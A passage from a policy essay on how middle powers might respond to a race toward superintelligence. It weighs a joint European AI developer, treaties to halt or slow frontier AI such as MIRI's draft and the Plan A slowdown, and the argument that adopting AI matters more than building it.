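| Staff | $65 billion |
| Temporary compute until the data centres open | $25 billion |
| Buying existing AI companies | $25 billion |
| Power plants and grid improvements | $10 billion |
| Running costs for energy | $3 billion |
| Access to foreign coding agents | $3 billion |

The items add up to between $486 billion and $511 billion. At least one looks too high. Leicht allows $10 billion for 150 senior researchers, but at $5–8 million a year each, they would cost less than $5 billion over four years. Correcting this would barely change the total, which depends mainly on chips. He wants about 3 million Nvidia Blackwell chips, which would draw 5 to 6 gigawatts. He guesses that one major American developer has already scheduled a buildout of roughly this size.

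The project would be structured as a private company, because Leicht knows of no other structure that can produce frontier models. About seven founders with outstanding records would run it, with a staff of some 3,000. It would absorb teams from companies such as Mistral and Cohere but would not build on either company, because he thinks top researchers regard them as failed players. To keep officials from interfering in the research, each government would appoint a "czar", a senior political figure who would explain the project to ministers and pass their concerns on to the project. Members would hand over most of their contribution at the start and could not take it back. In return they would own the company, as European governments did with the aircraft maker Airbus.

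Treasuries would have to pay for most of this. In a June interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, Leicht compared the project to a warplane, which a government buys for its capability rather than for profit. This is a reasonable answer to a finance minister who asks for a business case, but a warplane flies for decades, and Leicht expects a new frontier model to help for only about three months before the developer needs the next one. American companies can fund their next model from sales. The coalition would have to build a similar business, perhaps by pushing its own firms to buy from the shared developer, or keep paying after the four years end.

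### Surviving American retaliation

Leicht expects the United States to be hostile. It could impose tariffs on unrelated goods, stop sharing intelligence or put pressure on Europe over Ukraine. He offers no AI-specific solution beyond the point that a large bloc can withstand more pressure than one country. Washington could also offer data centres and an exemption from export controls to a single member, such as Britain, in return for leaving. The irrevocable payments are meant to make that offer less tempting.

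The project would be especially vulnerable to losing access to chips and coding agents, and Leicht considers chips the bigger problem. Nvidia would probably like another large customer, and he hopes it would lobby for permission to sell to the project. If that failed, the coalition would threaten to withhold the equipment and materials that American chip supplies depend on. The project would also need American coding agents at first, because American developers already use them for much of their research and a team without them would work much more slowly. Leicht proposes that the project pay a premium for access until it has built its own agents, and he suggests Chinese open models as an inferior substitute.

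He also hopes that Americans will not take the project seriously until its chips are installed, which is hard to reconcile with the rest of his plan. Several parliaments would have to approve a huge sum in public, and the founders would have to convince researchers in California that they would succeed, while American officials heard the same pitch.

### Whether Leicht changed his mind

Leicht has argued repeatedly against self-sufficiency. In *The Race Worth Winning*, published by the Carnegie Endowment, he and Dean Ball tell middle powers to compete at using AI. In *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, Leicht says that middle powers cannot catch up "in a free and fair market". That essay mentions the withdrawal of Fable 5, the event that prompted *The Moonshot*, so he was still making the argument afterwards.

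The two essays are mostly compatible. In *Periphery* he objects to cheap domestic substitutes that survive only because a government shields them from competition. In *The Moonshot* he estimates the cost of a developer that could match the American ones, with governments providing money that private investors would not. He recommends this only if the best models prove decisive and the United States proves too unreliable to supply them. Otherwise he prefers access deals, and he told 80,000 Hours that he was "not sold" on starting the project now. He would reconsider if Washington blocked those deals and governments wanted to build a developer.

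However, he now writes that sceptics like himself dismissed the worst case too readily, and that he had expected another year to arrange access. He says readers can take the essay as a plan or as proof that the idea is hopeless, and he expects that governments will not do it. If they tried and fell short, they could spend $500 billion and end up with the second-rate protected company he warns about in *Periphery*.

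### How far the coalition would have to climb

Spread evenly over four years, the coalition's $500 billion would be $125 billion a year. Tom's Hardware reports that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, so the coalition would spend about 17 percent as much. Brookings puts spending by those four companies and Oracle above $700 billion and concludes that no coalition of middle powers could approach that level.

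Leicht considers this kind of comparison misleading because the companies need most of their data centres to serve billions of users. The coalition's developer would have few customers at first and could devote nearly all its compute to research, so 17 percent understates its ability to compete. But the comparison also favours the project, because the companies' figure covers only capital investment, while more than a quarter of Leicht's budget goes to staff and political payments. The chips and data centres in his plan would cost about $70–75 billion a year, or 10 percent of the companies' total. The companies also have years of earlier investment to build on.

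Mistral, the leading European developer of language models, shows how far behind the coalition would start. In September 2025 it announced investments of about €1.7 billion, then worth $2 billion, which valued the company at nearly €12 billion, according to DW. Leicht's project would spend $2 billion every six days. Mistral runs one of the largest AI data centres in the EU and has American customers, yet WPXI reports that it has not kept pace with OpenAI or with Chinese rivals such as DeepSeek. A lack of money may explain much of this gap, but it is less clear that more money could close it quickly, since Meta has spent heavily on compute and researchers and has also struggled to reach the frontier.

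### Arriving too late

The main objection to joint development is that a rapid takeoff could end before the project delivers anything. If all goes well, Leicht expects a basic model within months of the first data centres opening and a frontier model about two years after the launch. Governments would first have to agree on members, money and sites. He estimates that a six-month delay would add at least $100 billion to the cost, because chips would be scarcer and American developers further ahead.

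Hiring would also become less useful. Researchers who change employers take methods with them, which Leicht regards as a largely legal form of industrial espionage, and a new developer could learn a great deal from them. But American companies are dividing their work into more secretive teams, and as AI agents do more of the research, fewer people will know how it all fits together. If a coalition waits until a takeoff is obvious, the people it can hire may no longer know enough.

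Governments can move fast in an emergency, as Germany did when it built terminals for liquefied natural gas within ten months during the 2022 gas crisis. A takeoff might also stall for lack of chips, and a coalition that had already installed 3 million of them would then be well placed for whatever came next. Neither possibility is a good reason to expect success, but missing the start of a takeoff would not by itself make the project worthless.

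Other supporters reply that the coalition does not have to lead. Abecassis and colleagues argue that a partnership that falls short of the frontier would still reduce dependence and give its members more weight in negotiations. Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture* recommends a shared open model, one or two steps behind the frontier, to keep the market competitive.

A shared European model could lower the price of American AI even if no one switched to it. Suppose the best American model is worth $100 to a German manufacturer for each machine it makes, and the European model, which costs almost nothing to use, is worth $70. The manufacturer would pay at most $30 for the American model, and losing access to it would cost the manufacturer $30 instead of $100. If the best model then improves until it is worth $300 while the European one reaches only $100, the seller can charge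 up to $200. The shared model protects the countries that own it only while it stays reasonably close to the best one, and a rapid takeoff makes that difficult.

Leicht rejects the fallback of building what he calls a fast follower. If the United States restricts access to the best models, he argues, a follower cannot see what to imitate and second place is useless. If it does not, countries can import them. A follower that did all its own research would cost almost as much as a leader. And if it published its models four months behind the frontier, the US government would probably be hostile anyway, because it would know that every dangerous ability would reach criminals four months after appearing at the frontier.

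Leicht's choice between full access and none leaves out cases where a seller raises prices, delays releases or attaches political conditions without ending sales. A country with a decent substitute can refuse such terms. The substitute would be much less useful in cyber defence, where an attacker may have the best model. The blogger guywj, in *The Future's Not Set*, admires Leicht's essay but worries that it could become a case for doing nothing. Building a fallback is the obvious alternative, provided its supporters admit that it offers bargaining power over ordinary uses but little security in the worst case.

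### What governments have funded

By December 2026 the nearest thing to a shared developer was the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI). France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Finland and Luxembourg launched it in Paris on 2 December with the European Commission's support. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* describes EFAI as a non-profit laboratory that a consortium of the member states will own. The French presidency values its initial resources at more than €1 billion, but not all of this is cash. Private partners, including the American chip company AMD and Germany's Schwarz Digits, have promised €800 million over five years in money, computing time and engineering help.

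The seven governments are also considering contributing 100 million hours of chip time a year. That equals about 11,400 chips running continuously, or less than half a percent of the 3 million that Leicht wants. Leicht's budget is nearly 700 times the private pledge, which works out at €160 million a year. The Centre for Future Generations, citing Epoch AI, says that from 2027 only organisations with billion-dollar budgets will be able to train frontier models.

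EFAI's founders instead want to study models of the physical world, new learning methods and tools for science, which is close to the alternative research that the European Council on Foreign Relations recommended. Leicht calls such bets long shots, because an American company with far more compute would probably find any better method first. But the bets are cheap, and the laboratory could produce good science even if it never gave Europe a substitute for an American model.

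EFAI's progress so far does not suggest it could keep up with a takeoff. It appears to have grown out of a Franco-German plan from November 2025. Bertuzzi (2026), in *Europe’s planned pioneering AI lab attracts backing of 30 researchers*, reported that the launch was due in late March 2026. The launch came eight months later, and work should begin in the second quarter of 2027, about a year and a half after the first announcement.

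Other European programmes are closer to ordinary model building. The European Commission has chosen a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn to build an open model with more than 400 billion parameters in all 24 official EU languages, according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan for multilingual AI dominance through open-source innovation*. Germany has allocated €125 million to seed new European laboratories, according to TechCentral.ie's *Germany allocates €125m to pan-European AI lab effort* (2026). The EU's much larger €10 billion for gigafactories pays for computing capacity and does not create a developer. At the Paris summit, Mistral and ASML also promised to build European compute for frontier models. TechCentral.ie's *European AI initiative aims to narrow the technology gap* reports that the summit's corporate projects still lacked final funding plans.

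All of these projects are European. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, called in October for like-minded countries to build AI together, according to Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026). Since then, several of the partners Leicht would most like to recruit have moved closer to Washington. In November Australia, Britain, Japan and South Korea signed an American-led declaration on AI supply chains under the Pax Silica initiative, according to Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026). They can still join a rival project, but they now have more to lose if they do. American officials expected Germany and the Netherlands, two of EFAI's founders, to sign a week later.

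## The case for preventing or slowing the takeoff

Supporters of access deals and shared laboratories take the race to superintelligence as given and want to help a country come out of it well. People who hold the prevention view think this is the wrong aim, and want outside countries to help stop the race or slow it down. They argue that a guaranteed supply of American AI is worth little if the race ends in a war, or with AI that nobody can control, and that a new European developer would only add another competitor.

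### Three ways a race could end

Amadori, Alfour, Miotti and Behrens make the most detailed argument for this view in *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*. In their model, the leader's advantage keeps growing once AI does most AI research, until it becomes a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate every other country. Because the United States and China can both see this coming, each would put the full weight of the state behind its programme. Unless an international agreement stops them, the race ends in one of three ways:

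- One power wins and dominates the world permanently.
- The developers lose control of their AI, and humanity dies out or permanently loses its power over the future.
- A power that is falling behind attacks the leader's AI programme while it still can, which starts a major war.

War is most likely if progress is easy to predict or observe, because a government that knows it will lose in two years has a strong reason to attack this year. But secrecy also carries risk. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles. Two governments could therefore both go to war expecting to win.

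Middle powers are too far behind to win such a race, and none of them can reliably stop it alone by withholding chips or making nuclear threats. Their remaining option is to ally with one superpower, which Amadori and colleagues call the "Vassal's Wager". Winter-Levy and Leicht call the same strategy bandwagoning, but the stakes here are much higher. For this to succeed, the superpower has to win without losing control of its AI or setting off a war, and then respect its ally's independence when the ally has no way to resist.

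An ally does well only if its patron wins, avoids catastrophe, and treats its allies well afterwards. Suppose, for illustration, that each of these has a 60 percent chance, given the ones before it. The chance of all three is then 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22 percent. Even at 80 percent each, it is only about 51 percent. This is a reason to want something besides the alliance, but not to give the alliance up, because nobody knows the real odds and a treaty might have worse ones. Britain or Japan, for example, can stay close to Washington while pressing it to slow down.

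Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that superintelligence would give the people who controlled it unprecedented power at home as well as abroad, probably too much for democratic checks to survive. An ally that relied on Congress or the courts to hold a US president to his promises might find that they no longer could.

The argument depends heavily on the winner of the race gaining a decisive advantage. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from superintelligence, and others who think spies would soon erase any lead. If they are right, the winner would be a stronger great power but not a permanent ruler, and allying with it would be much less risky. Amadori and colleagues also consider a world in which AI stalls before it can automate research. They make no detailed forecast, but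 they still expect middle powers to lose diplomatic weight if American or Chinese companies automate large parts of their economies.

### A treaty that starts without the superpowers

Amadori and colleagues followed their model with a plan for a binding agreement among middle powers that could begin without the consent of the United States or China. Its members would adopt a system of limits and inspections. For this system, Amadori and colleagues point to a draft by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that has long warned about superintelligence. MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would halt all work that advances the frontier of general AI. Countries would limit the size of training runs, ban dangerous research and track AI chips. MIRI thinks the halt could last for decades, because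 researchers still understand large neural networks poorly.

MIRI expects the United States and China to lead its agreement, while the middle-power plan is for a world in which they refuse. Members would stop exporting AI-related hardware and software to countries outside the agreement and would restrict imports of those countries' AI services. If an outside country continued dangerous research, members would impose targeted sanctions, then broad embargoes, and finally complete economic isolation. They would agree in advance which research triggered which penalty and impose it together, so a superpower would know the limits and have to spread its retaliation over the whole coalition. In extreme cases, members could treat the research as equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right of self-defence.

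The agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20 percent of the world's GDP and 20 percent of its population. Until then, no member would have to confront a superpower. The European Union and India together would roughly meet both conditions. Without India, the rich middle powers would easily meet the GDP condition but fall far short on population, so they would need several large poorer countries such as Indonesia, Nigeria or Brazil. This is one of the few plans in which richer countries need something that poorer ones have.

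As the coalition grew, countries would have more to lose by staying outside and less to lose by joining. Amadori and colleagues hope that the superpowers' rivalry would eventually help the coalition. If China joined, for example, the United States would face trade restrictions from China and the rest of the coalition, and would have little choice but to join too.

Most people's first objection is that outsiders cannot enforce a halt on countries so much stronger than they are. The United States could offer one member of the coalition a trade deal and threaten another with tariffs until the coalition fell apart. Heavy penalties for leaving might help, but they would also discourage countries from joining. The coalition would be most likely to last if its members' leaders were convinced that superintelligence would destroy their states even if everything went well for the winner, but few leaders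 talk as if they believe this.

Sanctions would also be hard to time. Amadori and colleagues accept that economic pressure works best early, and that a superpower close to superintelligence might put up with enormous losses for a chance at total victory. But early on, few governments would be frightened enough to break with their main trading partners. By the time they were, sanctions might no longer be enough, leaving only force in self-defence. Attacking an American or Chinese data centre could start the war the coalition had formed to prevent.

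Another draft treaty has similar difficulties. Article XII of the *If Anyone Builds It* treaty would let any member take "protective actions" against a country trying to build superintelligence, even one that had never signed. A small country would have this legal right but no means of using it. Except in emergencies, members would first try measures such as trade sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council, where both the United States and China have a veto.

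The middle-power agreement would also hurt its members' economies. Restricting AI services from outside would cut their companies off from the best models, which supporters of the access view want to prevent. A German exporter would have to compete with American firms that still had those models, and an Indian software company might lose both its tools and its American customers. The agreement could still be worthwhile to anyone who thinks the race has a large chance of ending in catastrophe, but someone who puts that chance at 1 percent would probably refuse it.

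### When a superpower might choose to stop

A coalition would need to apply much less pressure if a halt already served the superpowers' own interests. Katzke and Futerman think a mutual halt would, because they see the race as a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather that both stopped but will race if it expects the other to. Many people instead see it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman argue that anyone who believes superintelligence could defeat a great power's armed forces should also believe that losing control of it would be a mortal danger to the country that built it. A country in a trust dilemma needs proof that its rival has stopped, and inspections can supply that.

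*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models this argument mathematically. Two countries each choose to race or to pause. Racing makes a country more likely to win but brings a 15 percent chance that its victory ends in catastrophe for both. Pausing removes that risk. A safe win is worth 1, and if the winner takes everything, a safe loss is worth 0. The important quantity is C, which measures how bad a catastrophe is relative to how good a safe win is.

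Take two equally capable countries. If both pause, each has a 50 percent chance of winning safely, which is worth 0.5. If one races while the other pauses, its chance of winning rises to about 82 percent under one of their settings for how uncertain the technology is. Its expected payoff is then

0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15 × C)

This equals 0.5 when C is about 1.6. If a catastrophe is worse than that, neither country gains by breaking a mutual pause. But each would still race if it thought the other was racing, unless C is above about 8.9.

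Roussel and colleagues find four possible "worlds", depending on C and on how far ahead the leader is. With the settings above, their formulas give these values of C:

| World | What the countries do | Evenly matched | Leader has a 90% chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race | Below 1.6 | Below 1.0 |
| Trust | Both race or both pause, depending on what each expects | 1.6 to 8.9 | Does not occur |
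| Subversion | The leader pauses and the laggard races | Does not occur | 1.0 to 3.7 |
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | Above 8.9 | Above 3.7 |

A leader with a comfortable margin has little to gain from cutting corners, so it pauses readily. The laggard is more reluctant to pause, because a reckless sprint may be its only chance to catch up. This is a problem for people who want the United States to build a big lead and then slow down from a position of strength. The United States might well slow down, but it would take a greater fear of catastrophe to make China do the same than it would in an even race.

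A pause is also easier to sustain if winning matters less. If the winner's advantage falls from 1 to 0.7, evenly matched countries can sustain a pause once C is above about 0.8, half the earlier figure. Doubling the technological uncertainty has almost the same effect. Outside countries have no moves of their own in this game, but they could change its terms. If they kept strong economies and armies, the winner would gain less. They could also supply inspectors whom both sides trusted, or publish evidence that changed how the two governments saw the danger.

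The model makes a pause look easier than it would be. In the game, a pause eliminates the risk of catastrophe and still leaves each side with its usual chance of winning safely, so it is closer to a very careful race than to a ban. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that the two countries choose only once, and they expect that adding countries would leave less room for a pause. The 15 percent figure comes from surveys of experts, whose answers vary widely. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to prohibit superintelligence.

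Roussel and colleagues are also too hopeful about politics. The outcome depends on how bad governments think a catastrophe would be, and they argue that governments see it as increasingly bad. As evidence, they cite open letters, opinion polls, an executive order by President Biden and the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in 2023. But most of the official actions on their list date from 2023 and 2024, and President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. Rendall and colleagues quote his more recent slogan, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", but also judge that China does not yet seem bent on racing to superintelligence. If they are right, the United States may have more room to slow down than its rhetoric suggests.

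### Plan A

The most detailed proposal for a deal between the superpowers is *AI 2040*, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026. The group is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a race ends in human extinction or a permanent concentration of power. The new scenario, Plan A, is a recommendation, not a forecast. In it, the United States and China agree to a "verified slowdown" (quoted in Axios' *First look*, 2026), and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

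Daniel Kokotajlo explained the four principles of his team's plan in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Governments would ban the sudden acceleration that comes from automating AI research. Developers would publish how they train their models and what happens in their research data centres, but customers' conversations would stay private. Several companies in several countries would be able to catch up with the frontier. If the deal collapsed, the two sides would destroy the computing capacity they had added since signing it, so that a new race would not start with far more chips than the old one.

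In *Introducing Plan A*, the writer Scott Alexander, who contributed some text to the scenario, explains how the plan would work. The two governments would first take joint control of new AI chips, which only a few factories can make. They would then trace existing chips through sales records and electricity use, and move them into data centres that both sides could inspect. The planners estimate that this would account for 98.5 percent of the chips. A country that hid the rest would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion with them.

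Both countries would then raise the permitted level of AI together and pause in the mid-2030s, when systems were about as capable as the best human experts. Huge numbers of these systems would work on making superintelligence safe while other AIs and human staff watched them. Alexander does not want the pause to last too long, because arms control agreements tend to break down and better technology makes cheating easier. If a university's computers could one day train a dangerous model, the deal would have to include every country with a decent university, not just two.

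Kokotajlo's team estimates a 5 to 20 percent chance that Plan A or something like it happens. Kokotajlo himself thinks that even if it does, there is about a 15 percent chance of total catastrophe, and he defends the plan only as better than the alternatives.

In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman doubts that inspections could do as much as the plan needs. Each side would still have to trust the other's initial declarations, the monitoring devices, the inspectors and whoever settled disputes. He also notes that, by the project's own assessment, much of the necessary technology does not exist yet.

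A critical essay, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, objects that if each country could destroy the other's computing capacity, it might do so for reasons unrelated to superintelligence. For example, if China's economy depended less on AI chips than America's did, China could gain by destroying everyone's chips. Other countries would also suffer if their hospitals and banks relied on those chips.

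### What the others would get

In Kokotajlo's account, the agreement starts with the United States and China and eventually includes every country that has a major AI programme or controls part of the chip supply chain. Each country would regulate its own companies and be able to check on the other countries. The plan cannot work unless factories in the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan sell only to approved customers. It is less clear whether these governments could use that position to bargain, and Alexander describes the chip-making places outside the two powers as client states on short leashes.

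He also expects other countries to be observers without a vote. They would follow the rules and in return get data centres on their territory, access to the AI and a share of the wealth it produced. He says including them is not strictly necessary and calls it "a nice gesture". This is his own reading, which the AI Futures Project has not endorsed, but it is a fair warning about how other countries might fare in a deal between two great powers.

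Under Plan A, some countries would host data centres so that the superpowers could destroy them safely if the deal collapsed. The United States might build some of its new ones in Mongolia, next to China, and China might build some of its own in Canada. Each could then destroy its rival's machines without bombing its rival's territory. Canada would presumably want a lot in return for hosting data centres that are meant to be easy to destroy. On the access view, by contrast, a country hosts data centres because that gives the United States a reason not to abandon it.

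Kokotajlo's historical comparisons are also uncomfortable for outside countries. He likens the deal to nuclear non-proliferation, in which the leading power restrained itself to get an agreement. But the Non-Proliferation Treaty also divided its members into five recognised nuclear powers and everyone else, a division that remains more than fifty years later. In the same interview (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026), he compares the daily work of the deal to the contact between American and Soviet staffs during the Second World War. Those allies also agreed on Poland's new eastern border without the Polish government taking part.

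The strongest reply is that an uncontrolled race would leave outside countries much further behind. Under Plan A, developers would publish their methods, so a French or Indian company could learn in months what American companies now keep secret. More time would also help countries that are slow to train people and build power stations. But French and Indian companies would still need chips, and Washington and Beijing would control who could buy them. Before agreeing to enforce the deal, a middle power should therefore want it to guarantee a fixed share of new chips and a vote on any change to the rules.

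Growth could widen the gap between countries even if nobody cheated. The scenario caps growth at one doubling a year. If the leading economies doubled every year for a decade while another country grew by 50 percent a year, that country's economy would become about 58 times as large but shrink roughly eighteenfold relative to theirs. Its people would be very rich by today's standards, but its government would have much less influence in later negotiations. The promised share of AI wealth would have to be large and enforceable to make up for that.

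People who want AI's benefits soon object that a slowdown would postpone medicines and cheap expertise, and that the delay would hurt most in countries that now have too few doctors and teachers. Alexander answers that Plan A is slow only compared with an explosion. He imagines a cure for cancer by 2035, and in the scenario the economy grows by about 85 percent a year in the early 2030s. Kokotajlo adds that even if AI made no further progress, today's systems would transform the world over twenty years as much as the internet did. These answers work much better for a ten-year slowdown than for MIRI's halt, during which many patients waiting for a cure could die. They also depend on explosive growth being possible. If it isn't, a careful deal would prevent little harm, and its restrictions would still delay some useful products.

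### What governments have done since September

Leading AI executives called in September 2026 for slower AI development. Since then, none of the main AI decisions by governments outside the two powers has been a step towards a halt. Canada called for joint development, seven European countries launched their shared laboratory, and Australia, Britain, Japan and South Korea signed the Pax Silica declaration. The prevention plan needs countries like these to restrict trade with the United States rather than tie their chip industries more closely to it.

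These governments may still want a slowdown, since a country can both fund a laboratory and support a treaty. But a deal negotiated by Washington and Beijing alone would reflect only what those two wanted, and other countries would find it hard to add their own terms afterwards. Asia Research Institute's *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?*, an essay from Singapore that predates the September calls, recommends a more modest role than sanctions. Middle powers would use academic exchanges and non-governmental organisations to draw both superpowers into work on AI safety, and would join as many safety groups as they could. This would not stop a determined superpower, but it takes few resources, and it would give outside countries people who knew the subject and the negotiators if a deal became possible.

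## The case that adoption matters more than the frontier

People who hold the adoption view think a country gains from a technology mainly by using it throughout its economy, which it can do without having invented it. Denmark, for example, makes hardly any computers, but its firms and public offices use them very well. Supporters of this view therefore doubt that whoever has the best AI will have most of the power, which is the assumption behind plans for access deals, a shared developer or a treaty.

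### The race that is still open

Leicht and Ball make this case for middle powers in *The Race Worth Winning* (February 2026). They agree with the access view that middle powers will not build the best models, but they see this partly as a relief, because a government that gives up on building them can put its money and attention into getting imported AI into its ministries, hospitals and factories. They think a middle power can compete in adoption, and even lead.

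They don't pretend this will be easy. They describe it as the work of a generation and leave four large problems open:

- what contracts and technical arrangements would guarantee access to foreign AI
- how to change the public sector so that it can use AI well
- where in the AI economy a country could hold a bottleneck valuable enough to protect its prosperity and tax revenue
- how to support citizens when income moves from wages to capital, and from their own country to the countries that build AI

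Access comes first on this list, so the essay differs less from the access view than its title suggests. A country can't benefit from adoption if nobody will sell it the models.

Adoption could make access to foreign AI easier to keep, though. Leicht points out in *A Roadmap For AI Middle Powers* that foreign developers need a business reason to serve a country. If no profitable industry there uses AI, they may not offer their full range of products, especially if they also have to translate them and comply with local rules. A country whose shipyards and insurers already pay for a lot of AI is a more attractive market, but only while developers have capacity to spare.

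WiredGov's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* (2026), a press release about Britain and Canada, recommends adopting AI to automate labour-intensive farm work, make shipbuilding more productive and give more patients personalised care. It also recommends similarly narrow, practical uses in the armed forces, and argues that people will trust and accept AI only if safety is a priority from the start.

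### How the United States overtook Germany

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding uses history to argue that the countries that benefit most from general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computers, are the ones that spread them widely. These technologies take decades to pay off, and because they are useful in almost every industry, most of the gain comes from the many industries that use them. Ding thinks they therefore don't fit a common account of industrial power, in which a country invents something important, its companies dominate the new industry, and the profits carry it ahead of its rivals. Spreading these technologies requires what Ding calls skill infrastructure, meaning the schools, technical standards and professional bodies that produce a large supply of competent engineers.

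The United States pulled ahead in the industrial competition of the late 19th century, although Germany had seemed to be winning. Germany had the best chemists, and companies such as BASF and Bayer made most of the world's synthetic dyes, even though a British chemist had started that industry. Ding attributes the American lead largely to machine tools. American workshops had learned to cut metal parts so precisely that they were interchangeable, and the method spread from guns to sewing machines, bicycles and eventually cars.

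Each industry that took up machine-based manufacturing needed mechanical engineers, and American colleges and technical schools trained them in large numbers, mostly for ordinary factory jobs. Engineers also agreed on standard sizes for screws and fittings, so factories could more easily use each other's tools and parts. American science was still weaker than German science, yet by the First World War the average American worker produced more than a German or British one.

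This is good evidence that a country can get ahead without the best laboratories, but weaker evidence about a country that rents its technology from abroad. A factory that bought an American milling machine could use it for thirty years even if the US government objected, while an American developer can cut off access to a model overnight. The United States also had a huge domestic market and made many of its own tools, unlike a modern middle power.

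Under Ding's theory, the country with the best AI could also be good at using it. When he applies the theory to AI, he expects the United States to do better than China because it is better placed to spread AI skills through its economy. A middle power would have to compete with that advantage, and a takeoff might give it only a few years to do so, whereas American industry had decades to overtake Germany's.

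### Why laboratory progress reaches society slowly

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think countries will have much longer than that. They first published this argument in 2025 in *AI as Normal Technology*, a paper from the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call AI "normal" because they think people can stay in control of it and that it will change the economy over decades. They still consider it important, and compare it to electricity and the internet.

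"AI as Normal Technology" divides the path from laboratory to society into four stages, each with its own speed limit. Researchers find a new method, companies turn it into products, people learn to use those products, and organisations and laws adapt to them. A large language model belongs to the first stage and a code editor built on it to the second.

Narayanan's *AI as Normal Technology* slides for the World Bank use the electrification of factories as an example. Owners who replaced a steam engine with one big electric motor gained little. The large gains came decades later, after factories gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the flow of work. Changing an organisation can be harder when many parties have to agree. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor mention air traffic control, which still relies on mid-20th-century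 technology even though everyone can see the harm the delay does.

Narayanan and Kapoor reject fast takeoff, but in the guide they say their argument would hold even if AI began to improve itself, because many of the limits on AI lie outside the AI. If a system could design better drugs in an afternoon, trials in patients would still take time. They conclude that governments should worry less about how fast capabilities improve and more about how people use them. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* also distinguishes better models from their wider effects, and suggests that better capabilities will remove fewer of the barriers to those effects than people expect.

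Narayanan and Kapoor discuss a forecast that Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in 2021 as evidence that capabilities are a poor guide to effects. They found its technical predictions strikingly accurate but its predictions about society mostly wrong, and Kokotajlo accepted this. One forecast does not prove much, and this one supports their argument only in part, because if Kokotajlo is good at predicting the technology, his current warnings about how fast it will improve deserve some weight.

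*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo leads, disputes both slow diffusion and strict speed limits. One reason to agree is that AI could do some of the work of its own adoption. A capable AI agent might rewrite a company's software, train its staff and draft its application to a regulator, whereas an electric motor could not redesign a factory. The agent could not pour the concrete for a new production line or make the regulator answer sooner. So adoption would probably speed up most in office work and least in construction, healthcare and heavily regulated industries.

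Narayanan and Kapoor returned to AI risk in May 2026 with *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a reply to a commentator who thought AI's economic effects had been normal so far but that its cyber and biological risks justified unusual measures, including limits on what companies can release. They prefer resilience, which means preparing society to withstand attacks and accidents, though they accept that governments have been reluctant to pay for it. Countries that don't build frontier AI have more reason than most to favor this approach. Release limits imposed by Washington could cut them off from good models, but an Indian state government, for example, can back up its hospitals' records without anyone else's permission.

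### What surveys of adoption show

The 2025 essay supported its case with US data from August 2024, when 40 percent of adults used generative AI but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of work hours. Even if AI made those hours 25 percent more productive, output per worker would rise by less than 1 percent. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) objects to this use of the figures. The figures are also too old to show how people use AI agents now.

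In newer surveys by the US Census Bureau, about 18 percent of American firms said they used AI in November 2025 and about 22 percent in July 2026, a rise of half a percentage point a month. At that rate, half of American firms would be using AI in early 2031, and a two-year takeoff that started in July 2026 would end with about a third using it. These projections are only illustrations, because adoption rarely grows at a constant rate. The survey question also doesn't measure how much firms use AI, so a baker who asks a chatbot to write an advertisement counts the same as an insurer that has automated its claims processing.

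Large companies are moving faster. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, a survey from August, 40 percent of companies with more than $1 billion in revenue reported that they were scaling up AI agents, compared with 27 percent a year earlier. But the share reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 percent. This is consistent with companies installing AI before reorganising around it, as factory owners did with electric motors, but also with the agents not yet being worth much. The figures are self-reported, and McKinsey sells advice on AI.

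If American firms take years to reorganise, a Japanese or French competitor has time to do it first. The figures are less reassuring about a takeoff, because it would begin inside a few AI companies that already use their own models heavily. Slow adoption by other businesses, such as bakeries, does not affect how fast those companies can improve the next model. The figures are also a poor guide to Kenya or Bangladesh, where many people work in small or informal businesses. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* (2026), a memo from a workshop held with Carnegie, notes that people in such economies worry that AI will displace informal workers and reduce what exporters can charge for their labour. Some of these economies get AI through philanthropies that broker deals with American developers for particular uses, but it is unclear whether these arrangements can grow.

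### Buying AI together

Brookings proposed in September 2026 that middle powers use government purchasing to speed up adoption. Public authorities in the EU spend about €2 trillion a year, or 13.6 percent of GDP, on goods, services and building work. One percent of that is €20 billion a year, twice the maximum public funding for all the EU's planned gigafactories. Governments couldn't redirect all of the €2 trillion to AI, because most of it pays for things like roads and medicines, but even a small part would make them very large customers.

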